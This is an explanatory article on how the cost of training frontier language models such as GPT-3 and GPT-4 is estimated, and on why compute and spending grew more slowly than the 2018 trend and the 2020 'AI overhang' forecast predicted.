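# Spending on frontier AI training since GPT-3, and why it did not rise faster

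## What does it cost to train a frontier model, and how is the cost estimated?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It gets most of its abilities from one long computation called the training run. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model about ten times larger than any earlier one of the same type, and its results suggested that making a model larger could be enough to give it new abilities. Companies have since spent far more on training runs, although for the first few years spending grew more slowly than some observers had predicted. Judging that record requires knowing what a training run costs, which is hard to establish. Estimates of the computing bill for GPT-3 range from about $4 million to about $49 million. Most of the difference comes from what the estimators counted and the price they put on an hour of a chip's time, rather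 than from disagreement over what OpenAI did.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They start at arbitrary values, so the model's predictions are useless before training. To train the model, the developer runs text through it. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048. It adjusted the parameters once per batch of up to 3.2 million tokens, or somewhat under 100,000 times in total.

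All of this is arithmetic, and its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. Training compute means the number of FLOP in the whole run. The similar-looking FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed and describes a chip. A simple rule gives a good estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains where the factor of six comes from. Computing a prediction takes two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find the corrections takes about four more, because the algorithm needs one set of derivatives for the parameters and another for the intermediate results. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one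 another, because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the total operations.

GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters, usually rounded to 175 billion, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches the figure in the GPT-3 paper. Researchers also write this as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, meaning that a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 3,640 days, or about ten years.

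The rule is still used, with two adjustments for newer models. Many of these are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For such models, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters. One of its examples, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion tokens of training text, that gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times GPT-3's total. Counting all 400 billion parameters would overstate the compute thirtyfold.

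The other adjustment is for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates attempts at a problem and an algorithm adjusts it to make the better ones more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the rule of six for the first stage and calculates this one separately. Generating the attempts takes 2 operations per parameter per token, updating the model takes 6, and many set-ups use another 2 to compare the attempts with a reference copy of the model. An estimate that applies the rule of six only to the original training text therefore misses part of a recent model's compute. The rule is enough for GPT-3, which OpenAI did not train further for the 2020 paper.

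### How long the chips worked

To convert operations into money, we need to know how many hours the chips ran. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, graphics processors (GPUs) made by NVIDIA, in a cluster that Microsoft provided. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The share of the maximum speed that a training run achieves is called its utilization, and it can be low. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) gives a measured speed of 24.6 trillion operations a second per chip for GPT-3, a utilization of about 20%.

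Dividing 3.14 × 10²³ operations by that speed gives 12.8 billion seconds on a single V100, which is about 405 years, or 3.55 million chip-hours. Patterson and colleagues list 10,000 chips running for 14.8 days, which gives the same total. The total is more reliable than the separate figures for chips and days. According to their notes, OpenAI measured the speed, power draw and number of operations, but the notes do not list the chip count among the measurements. Brown and colleagues write only that the run used part of the cluster.

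A wrong assumption about utilization can badly distort a cost estimate. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on software for tracking the energy use of training, assumed a slightly faster V100 running at its full 130 trillion operations a second, and concluded that GPT-3's training was equivalent to 310 GPUs running for 90 days. That is 0.67 million chip-hours, less than a fifth of the figure calculated from the measured speed, so any price calculated from it is too low by the same factor.

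### Three prices for the same run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public method for converting chip-hours into dollars. The study, by Stanford University and Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, examines 41 frontier models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. The team's earlier web summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), has a sample of 45 and slightly different intervals. The figures below follow the later version of the paper.

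The *acquisition cost* is the price of buying all the hardware outright, including the servers and the network that joins them. Cottier and colleagues estimate it from the price of the chip, which for the V100 was $11,458 in May 2018. They multiply this by 1.69, the ratio of the complete server's cost per chip to the price of the chip alone, and then by 1.23 to include the network, which gives roughly $23,800 per chip. If GPT-3 was trained on 10,000 V100s, the hardware would have cost about $240 million to buy.

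The developer still has the hardware when the run is over, however, and can use it for something else. The *amortized cost* charges the run only for the value that the hardware lost in the meantime, plus electricity. It takes two formulas. The first gives what a chip is worth on the day training begins:

start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ exp[(training start − hardware availability) × r × ln 10]

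The difference between the two dates is in years, and *r* is the rate at which hardware loses value. Cottier and colleagues set *r* at 0.14 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) per year, which means a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year. The factor ln 10, about 2.3, converts powers of ten into the natural exponential. They chose this rate because it is how fast the price-performance of GPUs, the computing power per dollar, has improved, and a chip loses value mainly because newer chips do the same work for less. They argue that breakdowns matter little by comparison, since NVIDIA's warranty covers them.

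The second formula charges the run for its share of the decline:

amortized hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the bracket is the number of chip-years, and *r* × ln 10, about 0.32, is the fraction of its value that a chip loses per year. The formula approximates a curve with a straight line. For a year-long run, it gives a loss of 32% instead of the exact 28%, and the error is smaller for shorter runs. The estimate uses this approximation because it needs only chip-hours, which outsiders can often work out from training compute even if they don't know the length of the run or the number of chips.

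For GPT-3, the price above is for the V100 with 32 gigabytes of memory, which Cottier and colleagues date to March 2018, and they allow 90 days for delivery. When the start date of a run is unpublished, they count back from the publication date, subtracting the length of the run and another 60 days for testing and writing up. This puts the start of GPT-3's training in mid-March 2020. In the 1.7 years between delivery and the start of training, the $23,800 depreciates to about $13,700. Multiplying that by 405 chip-years and by 0.32 gives $1.8 million.

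Electricity has its own formula:

energy cost = price per kilowatt-hour × thermal design power × average share of that power in use × PUE × chip-hours

Thermal design power is the manufacturer's figure for how much power the hardware is built to handle. Chips seldom draw all of it, and the paper's estimate of the average for GPUs is 75%. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for cooling and losses in the building, so a PUE of 1.10 adds 10% to what the computers themselves consume. For GPT-3, a measurement can replace both thermal design power and the 75% average, since Patterson and colleagues report 330 watts per chip, including its share of the server. With a PUE of 1.10 and 3.55 million chip-hours, that comes to about 1,287 megawatt-hours. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost about $90,000, which brings the total for the run to about $1.9 million.

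The *cloud-price cost* is much simpler to calculate, as it is the number of chip-hours times the hourly price at which a cloud company rents out the chip. That price includes electricity, maintenance and the vendor's profit, so Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) treats cloud prices as an upper bound on the true cost. Cottier and colleagues asked providers for quotes, found that the listed prices are negotiable, and use the price for customers who commit for three years. For GPT-3, each extra dollar in the hourly price adds $3.55 million to the cost.

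### How far apart the prices are

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had an amortized cost of about $40 million and an acquisition cost of about $800 million. The gap depends on how long the training run lasts and how old the chips are. A three-month run on new chips uses up about 8% of their value. A two-week run on chips that have already lost much of their value uses up very little, which is why the ratio is wider for GPT-3, with an amortized cost of about $1.9 million and an acquisition cost of about $240 million. Estimates based on cloud prices are, on average, about twice as high as the amortized costs.

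The right cost figure depends on who needs it. A company that owns its chips and keeps them busy all year gives up roughly the amortized cost when it uses them for a few weeks to train a new model. A company without chips has to raise the acquisition cost or find someone willing to rent to it, so the acquisition cost is the better guide to who can enter the field and how much money they put at risk. Newspaper comparisons of two models' costs mean little when one figure is amortized and the other is not.

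Cottier and colleagues consider their acquisition costs accurate to within a factor of two for models trained on GPUs, and their amortized costs to within a factor of three or four. Costs are harder to estimate for Google's models because Google has never sold its own chips, called TPUs. Cottier and colleagues assign each TPU a cost of about $5,000, a middle value between an estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU.

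Only two models had known costs to check the estimates against. OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, cost $1.98 million according to its developers' logbook; the cloud method gives $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. BLOOM, a model by an open research collaboration, had a grant of about $3 million for the whole project. Its final training run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million; the cloud method gives $2 million and the amortized method $0.8 million. The amortized estimate was too low both times. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that developers who use someone else's machines pay more than the depreciation.

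Even amortized estimates vary with their assumptions. Epoch AI's 2023 report used a cruder method, which assumed that hardware lasts two years, every run achieves 35% utilization, and switches and cables cost nothing. With the V100 price above, this method gives an estimate of $1.3 million for GPT-3. Replacing the assumed 35% utilization with the measured 20% raises the estimate to $2.3 million.

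### From the final run to the whole project

The prices given so far cover only the final run, which produced the published model. Before it, developers train smaller models, test settings and abandon attempts that go wrong. They have good reason to be careful, since they may not be able to afford a second final run. Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some of their test questions in GPT-3's training text, but reported that the cost of training made it infeasible to retrain the model.

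Cottier and colleagues estimate that a whole project uses between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final training run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this range is thin. Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, which together took 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 14% of the main run. GPT-3's factor was therefore at least 1.14, and failed runs and other experiments must have raised it further. The developers of OPT-175B put their total at roughly twice the largest run, and BLOOM's energy figures imply a factor of about 2.7. The upper end of 4 is a judgement about how many large experiments a developer might need and isn't based on any particular project.

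*Development cost* adds the researchers and engineers to this compute. For staff, Cottier and colleagues multiply the number of people on a paper's list of contributors by the share of their time that went into the project (with a median of 20% for most models), by the length of the project, and by annual pay of between $210,000 and $690,000 including shares in the company. They did this for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra:

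| Share of development cost | With company shares in pay | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware, amortized | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research and engineering staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The staff row is the least certain. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, at 49%, partly because its paper lists 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little, and partly because Google's own chips are cheap for Google. The authors also warn that their pay figures may not suit a young company such as OpenAI in 2020, whose shares were hard to value. The table leaves out some costs, including the data centre's buildings and the acquisition of training data. Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, is a separate and often larger expense. Patterson and colleagues cite an NVIDIA estimate that it made up 80–90% of all machine-learning work.

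The study puts the amortized hardware cost of all of GPT-3's development at $4 million. This is close to the calculation above, since $1.8 million times the median factor of 2.2 is just under $4 million. If hardware made up between 47% and 64% of the total, GPT-3 cost between $6 million and $9 million to develop, including staff.

### Why the figures for GPT-3 disagree

Most people who wrote about GPT-3 at the time used higher numbers. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a July 2020 essay that predicted projects a hundred times larger within months, Andy Jones took the compute cost to be $5 million and guessed at another $10 million for labour. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 note on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, gave a range of $5 million to $12 million. The highest estimates, from 2022, were $12 million for the final run and $49 million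 for all the compute, each with a range that the estimator thought 90% likely to contain the true cost.

| Compute cost of GPT-3 | What it covers | How it prices the chips |
|---|---|---|
| $1.9 million | Final run, with electricity | Loss of value during the run, by the formulas of Cottier and colleagues |
| $4 million | Hardware for all of development | The same |
| $5 million (*Are we in an AI overhang?*) | Final run | $10,000 per V100, written off over one year |
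| $5–12 million (*AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*) | Training, not further specified | No derivation |
| $12 million ($5–33 million) | Final run | Rental price, less a discount |
| $49 million ($15–130 million) | Final run, experiments and failed attempts | The same |

Jones explains that his $5 million estimate assumes V100s that cost $10,000 each and perform 30 trillion operations a second, with the purchase price spread over a single year. Those inputs give about $3.3 million, so his estimate is about 50% more than his own assumptions imply. The assumed speed is close to the 24.6 trillion that OpenAI achieved, although it ignores the V100's tensor cores, the circuits that bring the chip up to 125 trillion. With the measured speed, Jones's method gives $4 million. He lowers the estimate by leaving out servers and networking, but raises it by writing off the chips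 completely in one year. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a chip loses only 28% of its value in that time.

Jones also gives a lower bound of about $90,000 for GPT-3's compute, based on a $1,000 gaming card with the same theoretical speed as a V100. He suspected that other bottlenecks made this figure unachievable, and measured utilization supports him, because the estimate assumes that every chip runs at its theoretical maximum. It also leaves out the network that lets thousands of chips work on one model.

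The 2022 estimate of $12 million for the final run starts with the price a cloud company charges customers who rent without any commitment, subtracts a discount for long-term customers or owners, and divides by utilization. Over 3.55 million chip-hours, that comes to $3.40 an hour, whereas the amortized method gives about 50 cents. The $49 million total also includes everything before the final run. The estimator assumed that total compute was three times that of the final run, with a range of two to five, based on a conversation with an industry researcher and some intuition. Three times $12 million is only $36 million, so the published total implies a factor closer to four, but the discrepancy matters little given an interval of $15 million to $130 million.

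Two differences explain almost all of the twelvefold gap between $4 million and $49 million. The price of a chip-hour accounts for a factor of nearly seven, and the allowance for experiments (about 4 against 2.2) for a factor of nearly two. OpenAI could settle the allowance by publishing its records. The price is harder to settle, because OpenAI used a cluster provided by its partner Microsoft rather than owning the chips or renting them at the public list price. Cottier and colleagues single out such partnerships as a case in which public rental prices are unreliable. Depreciation on Microsoft's hardware probably understates what the final run cost OpenAI, and the public price probably overstates it, which puts the cost somewhere between $2 million and $12 million.

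## Did spending after GPT-3 rise more slowly than expected?

Whether spending after GPT-3 rose more slowly than expected depends on whose expectation we use and when we check it. For more than a year, nobody published a larger training run. The two best-known forecasts of the period had implied much larger ones, so by 2021 the field seemed to have stalled. But by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the compute used in the largest run had grown since GPT-3 at about the average pace of the previous decade.

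### A doubling every 3.4 months

Two years before GPT-3, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing by a factor of about 11.5 per year. Moore's law, under which computer chips improve twofold about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. An earlier wording of the post, which AI Impacts quotes, gave 3.5 months, and both figures still circulate.

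The analysis behind that summary, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Google's DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Where a paper gave enough detail, the analysts counted the operations directly. Otherwise they estimated them from the number of chips and the training time, usually assuming a GPU utilization of a third. For AlexNet, which trained for five to six days on two gaming cards, the two methods give 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The analysts aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend that spans more than five orders of magnitude.

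Better chips explain only part of the increase. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014 most of the results on the chart used between one and eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 they used ten to a hundred. By 2018 OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware with a purchase price in the single-digit millions of dollars. (The same measure for GPT-3, two years later, comes to about $240 million.)

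OpenAI saw room for several more years of growth. The world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, and most neural-network computing went to inference, so companies could buy or repurpose far more chips for training. OpenAI made no firm prediction, saying only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. Less than two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

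### A hundredfold jump within months

Andy Jones's essay *Are we in an AI overhang?*, from July 2020, was much bolder. Jones used "overhang" to mean a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI for some time but haven't because nobody has realised it is possible. When somebody finally builds it, the system is far more capable than anyone expected. He worried that the world was already in an overhang, and that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, with timelines "measured in months".

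Jones based his argument on the budgets of large technology companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. That adds up to $120 billion, which Jones rounded to $100 billion. He put GPT-3's compute at $5 million, so a run a hundred times larger would cost $500 million at the same price per operation. Jones allowed for $1 billion or more, and $1 billion is about 1% of what the three companies spent each year. He cited Waymo, the self-driving car company, as a precedent, because it was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that he thought would take much longer to reach the market.

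Jones's arithmetic is inconsistent. In one passage $1 billion pays for a hundredfold increase over GPT-3, and in another for a thousandfold increase. At his price of $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, $1 billion buys a million petaflop/s-days, or about 275 times GPT-3. His conclusion still holds, because it only requires the cost to be small compared with $100 billion. The cost of GPT-4 suggests that he had the right order of magnitude, at least for buying the hardware outright. Cottier and colleagues put the acquisition cost at $800 million for a run about 64 times the size of GPT-3, although on newer chips than Jones had in mind.

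A hundredfold jump was also more plausible in July 2020 than it may look now. According to Epoch AI's table of training costs, OpenAI used 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2, which it published in February 2019. GPT-3, published fifteen months later, took about 165 times as much compute, and the amortized cost rose from about $4,000 to about $2 million. Jones was predicting that much richer companies would repeat a step OpenAI had just taken. One reader of the essay noted that Google had needed only half a year to train a model eight times larger than GPT-2, and wouldn't have been surprised by a trillion-parameter model before the end of 2020.

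The essay gave no date, but Jones later said that he considered eighteen months the upper limit of a timeline "measured in months", which puts the deadline in January 2022. At OpenAI's doubling time, a hundredfold increase over GPT-3 would have taken almost 23 months, until April 2022. The two expectations were therefore only about three months apart, and the same evidence can test both.

### The largest published runs, 2020 to 2023

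The table below lists the main large training runs from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Compute and amortized costs come from Epoch AI. Cloud-price costs come from Stanford's 2024 AI Index, as reproduced in Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time*. They are available for only some models.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Amortized cost | Cloud-price cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
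| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 | $2 million | $4.3 million |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | August 2021 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.2 | $0.8 million | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 | $4 million | $6.4 million |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 2.0 | $0.6 million | – |
| LaMDA (Google) | February 2022 | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.1 | $0.2 million | $1.3 million |
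| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 | $3 million | $12.4 million |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 1.4 | $0.7 million | – |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | November 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 8 | $5 million | – |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 | $40 million | – |

GPT-3 remained the largest training run by compute for over fourteen months. The first model to pass it, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, used less than 20% more compute, and at the end of 2021 the largest run still used less than three times as much as GPT-3. PaLM was the first substantial increase. Even after PaLM, Meta published a model that used only about 40% more compute than GPT-3.

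Growth looks faster when measured by parameters. In January 2021 Google published Switch, a mixture-of-experts model that has several times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only some of them at a time. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 8.2 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's total. The reader who expected a trillion parameters by the end of 2020 was nearly right about the number, but reaching it didn't require a larger budget.

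The table leaves out FLAN 137B, which Google published in September 2021. Epoch AI lists it at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times GPT-3's compute. By the rule of six, a model with 137 billion parameters would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens of text to reach that figure, eight times as many as GPT-3. The listed cost of $200,000 is the same as LaMDA's, although LaMDA took less than a fifth of the compute. That cost fits a run of LaMDA's size much better, so the compute figure is probably too high. If it is correct, the largest run grew considerably faster in 2021 than the table shows.

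The dollar figures are less reliable for comparing companies. Gopher used almost three quarters of the compute of Megatron-Turing NLG, yet its amortized cost is about a seventh as high. Much of that difference reflects the uncertain cost of Google's in-house chips. The same problem affects PaLM, whose amortized cost is 1.5 times that of GPT-3, while its cloud-price cost is almost three times as high. Compute is therefore the better measure of how fast the largest runs grew.

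### The slowdown as it looked in April 2021

By the spring of 2021, people had begun to notice that the larger runs had not appeared. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Alex Lyzhov added newer models to OpenAI's chart. He found that the compute of the largest run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Returning to the trend would have taken a run roughly 100 times larger than GPT-3, which he estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. He concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it.

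The main dispute over these calculations was about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. An earlier estimate put its training at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have meant that the trend roughly held into 2019. The estimate assumed that DeepMind trained 600 versions of the program for 14 days each. Lyzhov replied that the 14 days covered the whole league of competing versions. He arrived at 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP using DeepMind's later paper, which described 12 types of agent trained for 44 days. A commenter then pointed out that he had confused chips with the boards that hold several of them, and corrected the figure to 6 × 10²². Epoch AI now lists 1.1 × 10²³. All three lower figures are below GPT-3's training compute, so the correction doesn't change Lyzhov's conclusion.

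The comparison's starting point is a more serious problem. The largest run on OpenAI's chart was AlphaGo Zero, and GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute. In an analysis of compute trends with data up to May 2024, Epoch AI treats AlphaGo Zero and its close predecessor AlphaGo Master as outliers. Most of their compute went into simulating games of Go to produce training data, whereas a language model learns from text that already exists. Including the two systems makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models' compute grew 4.2-fold per year after 2018 without them, and 3.3-fold with them.

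To see how much this matters, we can leave out the game-playing systems. The largest remaining run in Epoch AI's table at the time of OpenAI's post is the image classifier ResNeXt-101, with 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 36 times as much, so there were about five doublings in the three years up to April 2021, compared with less than one when game-playing systems are included. At the rate of OpenAI's trend, there would have been ten or eleven. Growth in other kinds of AI had therefore slowed to about half the trend's rate, but had not stopped.

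Even AlphaGo Zero's compute figure can depend on what is counted. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times less than Lyzhov's comparison implies, presumably because the new figure leaves out the simulated games. The listed cost is still $600,000, which probably includes the games, because 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP would have cost only about $4,000 at GPT-3's cost per operation.

In the same month, Jones replied to a reader of his essay *Are we in an AI overhang?* who had pointed out that, nine months on, nobody had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones said he now found the essay "pretty 'shrill'", regretted not having made more concrete predictions, and agreed that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He thought one mistake was treating his own strong reaction to GPT-3 as typical. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work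 on AI safety, even among people you would expect to do so.

Jones still believed that AI projects could run on vastly larger budgets, but concluded that persuading the people who controlled the money was much harder than he had thought. He added that he was "not unhappy" about it. He revised his forecast, giving a substantial chance of something ten times larger than GPT-3 within eighteen months and calling a hundredfold increase in that time very unlikely.

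The revised forecast also turned out slightly too high. In January 2022, eighteen months after the essay, the largest run in Epoch AI's table was 2.7 times GPT-3. Counting from his reply instead moves the deadline to October 2022, by which time PaLM had reached eight times GPT-3. The first model in the table to exceed 100 times GPT-3 is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, about 41 months after the essay.

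### GPT-4 against the forecasts

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so any comparison depends on an outside estimate. Epoch AI's trend analysis uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, rounded from the figure in the table above. That is about 64 times GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or about six doublings. The two models appeared 33.5 months apart, which gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, or growth of about 4.4-fold per year.

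If the largest training run had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have doubled almost ten times over the same period, growing about 930-fold. GPT-4's training run was smaller than that rate implies by a factor of nearly fifteen.

Other measurements of the trend would have led to very different expectations. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 notable systems from 1952 onwards, compared with the 15 behind OpenAI's original trend. They separated an ordinary group, whose compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022, from a much larger-scale group that began with DeepMind's first AlphaGo in late 2015 and doubled only every 9.9 months. They argued that analysts who mixed the two groups could find either very fast growth or almost none, depending on the years they looked at. This would explain why OpenAI and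 Lyzhov got such different results.

The next table applies each growth rate to GPT-3 and carries it forward to March 2023.

| Basis for the expectation | Growth per year | Implied multiple of GPT-3 by March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, largest runs, 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 930 |
| Epoch AI, frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9× | 220 |
| Epoch AI, summary of recent trends, data to May 2024 | 4–5× | 50–90 |
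| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 60 |
| Epoch AI, all notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2× | 26 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 10 |
| Actual growth, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 4.4× | 64 |

GPT-4 is in the middle of this range. It fits the summary figure of 4–5× well, but this is limited evidence because Epoch AI's data run to May 2024 and include GPT-4. A fairer test uses only what was known when GPT-3 appeared. Epoch AI reports two such rates, 3.2× for all notable models and 6.9× for the frontier. Extrapolating the frontier rate gives a run more than three times larger than GPT-4, while extrapolating the rate for all notable models gives one less than half its size.

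Sevilla and colleagues' estimate for ordinary models, which uses data from before GPT-4, comes within 10% of the actual increase. This is partly luck, because they did not classify GPT-3 as an ordinary model. Their estimate for large-scale models is off by a factor of six. It rests on only 16 systems, which they chose by intuition and later justified with a statistical test, and they warned that the apparent slowdown in this group might be noise.

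Using publication dates also affects the result slightly. *Slowdown After 2028* states that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, some time before the public learned of it. GPT-3's training run probably ended around the start of April 2020. If GPT-4's ended in mid-2022, the increase took 27 months and growth was about 6.3× per year. That is close to the frontier's 6.9× per year before 2020, but still well below OpenAI's trend.

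### When the shortfall arose

Most of the shortfall arose in the first seventeen months. From GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, in October 2021, the largest run grew 2.7-fold. At OpenAI's doubling time it would have grown 29-fold, more than ten times as much. In the next seventeen months, up to GPT-4, the largest run grew about 23-fold, doubling every 3.8 months. This was almost as fast as the trend that seemed to have ended in 2021, so the gap widened only from about tenfold to about fifteenfold. The second period does not establish a new growth rate, because the estimate rests on two end points and GPT-4 was exceptionally large for its time. The timing of the shortfall is clearer, since moving the dates by a few months would not change it.

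These comparisons start from GPT-3's actual size, whereas *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used OpenAI's trendline itself. On the day GPT-3 appeared, the line was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, over five times what GPT-3 used. By the end of 2021 it had passed one million, about a hundred times the roughly 10,000 used for Megatron-Turing NLG. Extending the line to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, gives about 19 million, or about eighty times GPT-4's roughly 230,000.

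The same report explains why OpenAI's trend could not have lasted much longer. Lohn and Musser calculated that, at Google Cloud's prices, the training run implied by the trendline for the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. By May 2023, a single run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, which they put at $13.25 billion, and by 2026 it would have cost more than US GDP. Cheaper chips would have delayed this by less than a year, even if computing power per dollar doubled every two years. They concluded in January 2022 that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* also says that growth slowed at the start of the 2020s.

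Spending followed a similar path to compute, with an even longer delay. Epoch AI estimates that the amortized cost of the largest run was $2 million for GPT-3, $4 million for Megatron-Turing NLG and $3 million for PaLM, almost two years after GPT-3. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs has grown 2.4-fold per year since 2016. At that rate, a run in April 2022 should have cost about $10 million. PaLM was also below the trend when measured in cloud prices, which make Google's chips look relatively more expensive. On that measure, it cost 2.9 times as much as GPT-3, while the trend implied 5.5 times.

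GPT-4 then brought spending above the trend, with an estimated amortized cost of $40 million, compared with the roughly $23 million the trend implied by March 2023. The cost grew about twentyfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or 2.9-fold per year. Cottier and colleagues find almost the same rate for frontier models overall when they exclude those trained on Google's chips. Their estimate of the cost of the hardware used in all of a model's development rose similarly, from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. Compute grew faster than cost because each dollar bought roughly three times as many operations in GPT-4's run as in GPT-3's.

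Published runs may also exaggerate the pause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much compute OpenAI used for research and development between 2018 and 2025, including experiments and final training runs but not inference. It takes spending from the tax filings of OpenAI's non-profit and from Epoch AI, then converts the dollars into FLOP using guesses about chips, prices and utilization. The estimates fall close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which indicates steady exponential growth. This suggests that OpenAI kept expanding its computing through 2020 and 2021, even though it published no model larger than GPT-3 in that time. However, a rough fit over seven years could hide a slow year or two.

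## Why did companies with the money not spend it on larger models?

In 2020 Google had far more money and computing power than OpenAI, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of model GPT-3 is. Yet Google took almost two years to publish a training run several times larger than GPT-3's. Apart from technical obstacles, the likely explanations are what managers believed, how they allocated their chips, and how much they expected a larger model to earn. Companies seldom publish their budget decisions, so the evidence is mostly release dates, former employees' recollections and outsiders' inferences.

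### Who believed in scale

The scaling hypothesis is the view that enlarging existing kinds of model is enough to produce far more general abilities. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that OpenAI's leading researchers accepted this view and that their counterparts at Google's two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, did not. He considered Google Brain too practical for expensive speculation, though willing to build a very large model if it might improve Google Translate. He thought DeepMind expected to build general intelligence one module at a time, using the brain as a guide. It would spend heavily once someone had found a method that scaled, as it did for the game-playing program AlphaZero, but it would not stake the company on one idea. OpenAI was smaller and had no parent with Google's income. It could not have won by DeepMind's method, so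 it had little to lose by betting on scale.

In October 2020 Gwern noted that, apart from GPT-3, nobody had yet published a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with more than 17 billion parameters. But DeepMind was further along than its publications showed. According to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for Rethink Priorities in 2022, DeepMind had trained Gopher by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper and a year before it announced the model. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) quotes him as saying that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

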